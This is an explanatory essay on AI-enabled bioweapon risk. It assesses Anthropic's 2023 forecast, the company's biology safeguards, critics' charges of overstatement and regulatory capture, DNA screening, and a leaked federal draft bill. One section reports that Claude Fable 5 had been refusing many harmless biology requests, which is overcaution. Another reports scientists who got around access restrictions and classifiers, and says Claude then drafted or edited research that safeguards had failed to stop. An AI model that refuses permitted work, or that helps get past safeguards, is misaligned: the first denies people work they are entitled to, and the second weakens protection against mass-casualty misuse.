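MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's later judgment on Mythos 5.1, noted that the company treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. This does not necessarily mean Anthropic has confirmed that the models can do so, because it can apply a category as a precaution, as it did with ASL-3 for Opus 4.

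Stronger safeguards have also made the models less useful to ordinary biologists. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85%, because the model had been stopping too many harmless ones. Anthropic continued to bar sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

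The newest version, released in November, comes in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### The accounts Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of real users doing biological research that could support weapons development. All five involved working scientists who had got around the company's restrictions on where people can use Claude.

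- Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models kept this work on two of Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that most of their help was clerical.
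- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- The other two cases concerned toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic concluded that researchers connected to hostile states were using Claude for work with possible military uses, often knowingly. It did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it wrote that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats". The Washington Examiner described scientists using the models to develop biological weapons, which goes well beyond what Anthropic concluded. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and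 found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Outsiders can't verify the cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions involved. It wanted to protect the scientists, who may have done nothing wrong. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted one outside academic, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun. He commented on who should decide what is safe, saying that AI companies had to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

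### How the 2023 forecast turned out

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026, and he was largely right about how much models would know. By 2025 they were beating virologists on troubleshooting questions, and by June 2026 Anthropic was treating its best model as able to help significantly with a known weapon. But he had warned of models that could fill in *all* the missing pieces. Opus 4 still did poorly on key parts of the process in May 2025, and Anthropic keeps some of its most sensitive results private, so the public can't tell how many gaps remain.

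The evidence on uplift is weaker. Models clearly help people write plans and solve problems on a computer, but the best laboratory evidence shows a modest and uncertain benefit. The models tested were about a year old when the forecast period ended, so this evidence may understate what mid-2026 models could do.

The users in Anthropic's five cases were already experts, so none of the cases is the kind of attempt Amodei warned about, in which a novice tries to make a weapon.

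Anthropic reported no biological attack using Claude. Amodei's forecast was about models without safeguards, so the lack of reported attacks doesn't show that he was wrong. Trials that remove the safeguards are a better test of his forecast, but they would need to be repeated with current models to determine whether he was right. Nobody knows how many people would have tried an attack, so the lack of reports also doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

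## Is the warning overstated, self-serving or too weak?

Critics have called the warning overstated, self-serving and too weak, and each charge has some truth in it. Amodei's warning is plausible, but it depends on assumptions about attackers that nobody has been able to test. Anthropic would gain from some of the rules it wants, though they would bind Anthropic too. The charge of weakness became more credible in October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

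### Motive and ability

Amodei made the fullest case for the warning in his January 2026 essay. Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and he thinks few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a good career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill large numbers of strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline.

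There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks even they could not have made or obtained one. He fears that AI will give virologists' skills to loners who don't have the same reasons for restraint.

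An example with invented numbers makes the assumptions easier to see. Suppose 10,000 people over ten years want to cause a deadly epidemic. The number who would build the weapon is 10,000 times the share who could make it, times the share of those who would see the work through.

| Case | People with intent | Share able | Share who persist | Expected attacks in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
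| AI doubles the share able | 10,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.02 |
| AI makes many people able | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| AI makes many people able, but few persist | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

The jump to ten attacks comes entirely from a thousandfold rise in the share of people able to carry one out. Doubling that share barely changes the total, so the doubling or tripling that Amodei estimated for some areas in mid-2025 is far too small. His argument holds only if models give a real chance of success to people who would otherwise have almost none. In January, he thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching that point for someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology.

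If one attack killed a million people, the doubled share would still add 10,000 expected deaths over the ten years. Someone who weighs risks by expected deaths can therefore support precautions without believing that AI will transform what novices can do.

### Could they do it, and would they?

In 2023 skeptics told Amodei that everything an attacker needed was already on Google. He says this was never true, and he told the Senate so that year. He adds that by the end of 2023 models gave more help than Google on some steps. Anthropic's later planning trial with Opus 4 supports him.

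The public evidence was thinner when California debated SB 1047. In a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Scott Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or weapons. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) cited press interviews with biosecurity experts, one of whom said the tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. He also cited OpenAI and Anthropic, including Amodei's Senate testimony. Neither Lofgren nor Wiener cited an experiment comparing how people performed with and without a model.

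Laboratory skill is harder for a model to supply than information. Amodei answers that a model can act like technical support, guiding an ordinary person through the work for weeks or months and helping to find out what went wrong. But a novice in a laboratory has more trouble describing a fault than most people who call technical support. Active Site's trial also found no clear benefit from AI. The objection about laboratory skill was strong against the models of mid-2025, but it may be weaker now.

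Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could use AI to make a bioweapon might not want to. They might infect themselves, and a disease is hard to aim at particular victims. It also doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed individuals may also lack the patience for months of work.

He considers this "very flimsy protection", mainly because a single successful attack would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Motives also change, and some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Advances in biology might make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new motive.

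Biological agents account for 0.02% of past terrorist attacks, according to a medical study cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but that record can't settle whether the warning is overstated. Terrorists may have avoided biology because it was too difficult or because they preferred bombs and guns. If difficulty was the reason, AI could change their choice. AI might also reduce the patience required by planning the work and catching mistakes earlier, which would increase the share of terrorists who persist as well as the share who are able.

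Amodei says he would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out. He is worried about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

### Controlling DNA instead of models

Another way to stop an attacker is to withhold the materials. In August 2024, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly, to oppose SB 1047 (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They said the bill had no sound evidentiary basis, and that AI-assisted weapons should be dealt with through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. They also argued that a California law could not stop somebody in another state from putting a dangerous model on the internet.

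Physical controls have the advantage that a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used, even one that was stolen or had no safeguards. But Lofgren and Eshoo were too confident in the controls that already existed, which they called robust for many physical threats. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. When he wrote, no federal rule required suppliers to screen their orders.

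In June 2026, Amodei signed an open letter asking Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their sales and keep records of them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI also signed, and Semafor named Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another signer. The signers wrote of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons, which is more cautious than what Amodei said in 2023.

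AI executives were asking Congress to regulate a different industry, which might invite cynicism, but some companies in that industry agreed with them. The DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and many suppliers already screen voluntarily. In February, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers.

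Amodei calls screening a complement to safeguards on models, "not a substitute". The invented example shows why he might want both. If screening stops nine in ten of the people who could otherwise succeed, ten expected attacks become one. If safeguards on models independently stop nine in ten of the rest, the expected number falls to 0.1. Screening also misses attackers who have no need to order DNA, such as Ivins, who worked in an Army biodefense laboratory.

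The same arithmetic also supports the critics. Whichever measure comes first prevents nine attacks, and the other prevents only 0.9 more, so good screening would weaken the case for an expensive law on models, at least for biology.

### Who gains from the rules?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses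 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, made a similar charge in its headline, which claimed that Amodei's fears "conveniently" crush his competition.

The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Testing, audits and lawyers cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which can spread the expense over far more customers. Wiener answered that SB 1047's $100 million threshold left out startups. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that this was dangerous too, because if only a few big companies have to comply, they can influence the regulators to protect their own power.

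Small companies can also suffer from rules that don't apply to them. Many build their products on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Lofgren argued in her first letter that developers would stop releasing such models if they were liable for what other people did with them. She cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised the government to watch for risks from open models but not to restrict them yet. Wiener replied that developers would not need the ability to shut down a model that had left their possession. That answered her complaint about compulsory "kill switches" but not the one about liability.

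Bioweapon rules could be especially hard for open-weight developers to meet. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own systems, but a developer that gives its model away can't make users keep a classifier switched on. A law requiring strong protection against biological misuse might therefore cost Anthropic little more than it already spends, while preventing a rival from releasing an open model. This doesn't prove bad faith, because if a model could guide a novice to a bioweapon, releasing it without lasting safeguards would be dangerous whoever benefited from a ban.

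Anthropic asked for a looser version of SB 1047, which fits poorly with Sacks's theory that the company wants to burden its rivals with compliance costs. But companies also benefit from loose rules, so the request doesn't show that Anthropic was acting against its own interests.

Amodei gave his own explanation in a December 2026 post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He thought the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it. He wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments himself and tried to soften the industry's opposition. He also read economic theory on regulatory capture and, though hardly a neutral judge, decided that capture happens in some industries but that critics were wrong to apply the idea to AI regulation as they did.

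Better evidence comes from Massachusetts, where a proposal in the state senate would require large developers, including Anthropic, to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with the other two companies over the proposal. Amodei counts Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for more than SB 53 requires. If compliance costs gave large companies a big advantage, Google and OpenAI should have welcomed the proposal.

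Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a different complaint on 5 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and said he could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". The passages Stan quotes are about human extinction, not bioweapons, and they accuse Amodei of spreading panic rather than of exaggerating a danger to sell shares.

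Frightening claims could help a share sale by making the product sound powerful, or hurt it by inviting regulation. Amodei began warning about bioweapons more than three years before the listing, so the listing can't be why he started.

### Does Anthropic ask for too little?

Other critics think Amodei means what he says but leaves his own company too much control. In the September essay, Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there. Without that backing, he argued, evaluators would depend on the industry for their pay, or earn so much less than the people they were checking that they would soon apply to join them. He thought they would end up like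 Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

Karpf was right that a voluntary arrangement is weak. He went too far when he wrote that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already proposed in June that the government should be able to block releases. In November, Stanton reported, Amodei said that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, and he wanted the law to require embedded evaluators.

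Karpf's suspicion had some basis. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), Amodei had endorsed a regulator like FINRA in August. American brokerage firms police themselves through FINRA, under government supervision.

Anthropic has also changed its own rules at a convenient time. In May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, complained that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, which matters for biology because classifiers offer no protection once someone has stolen the model.

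Senator Bernie Sanders has asked AI companies to pause development, which goes much further than stronger evaluations. In a letter to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, he quoted earlier promises by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if the risks became critical, and told all three that this point had been reached.

### The leaked federal bill

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

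The word "imminent" is a poor fit for bioweapons. A model that can guide a novice in making one is dangerous from the day of its release, but a court might not call the danger imminent when the attack could be months away and nobody could say who would carry it out.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and found it much weaker in several ways:

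- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.
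- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim did prefer the draft's provisions on company security. He also credited it for addressing models that escape control and AI that automates AI research.

The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic had urged Congress in June not to block state AI laws before setting federal standards. The draft was technically consistent with that position because it would have created a federal system. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counted as a safe model, so Congress would have had to pass another law whenever the rules needed tightening.

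Anthropic defended the draft at first. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He added that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering so little at the start of negotiations had signaled that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise.

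Amodei went further in his December post. He took responsibility for the mistakes, agreed that the draft overrode too much state law, and said that Anthropic should not have written something that looked like a complete bill. He said he had never read the draft because the company was not making a serious push to pass it, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October. He promised that Anthropic would now support federal rules that mainly set a minimum and leave states free to adopt stricter ones.

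He did not change his position on the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it follow a careful process, and that having to justify itself to a judge will make it more rigorous. He acknowledged that this could look self-serving and that Anthropic has its own biases. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Calvin, because a court could review the agency's reasoning and still weigh the danger of releasing a model against the drawbacks of blocking it.

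Amodei wrote that Anthropic's actions would soon show whether the company meant what it said. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill on AI.
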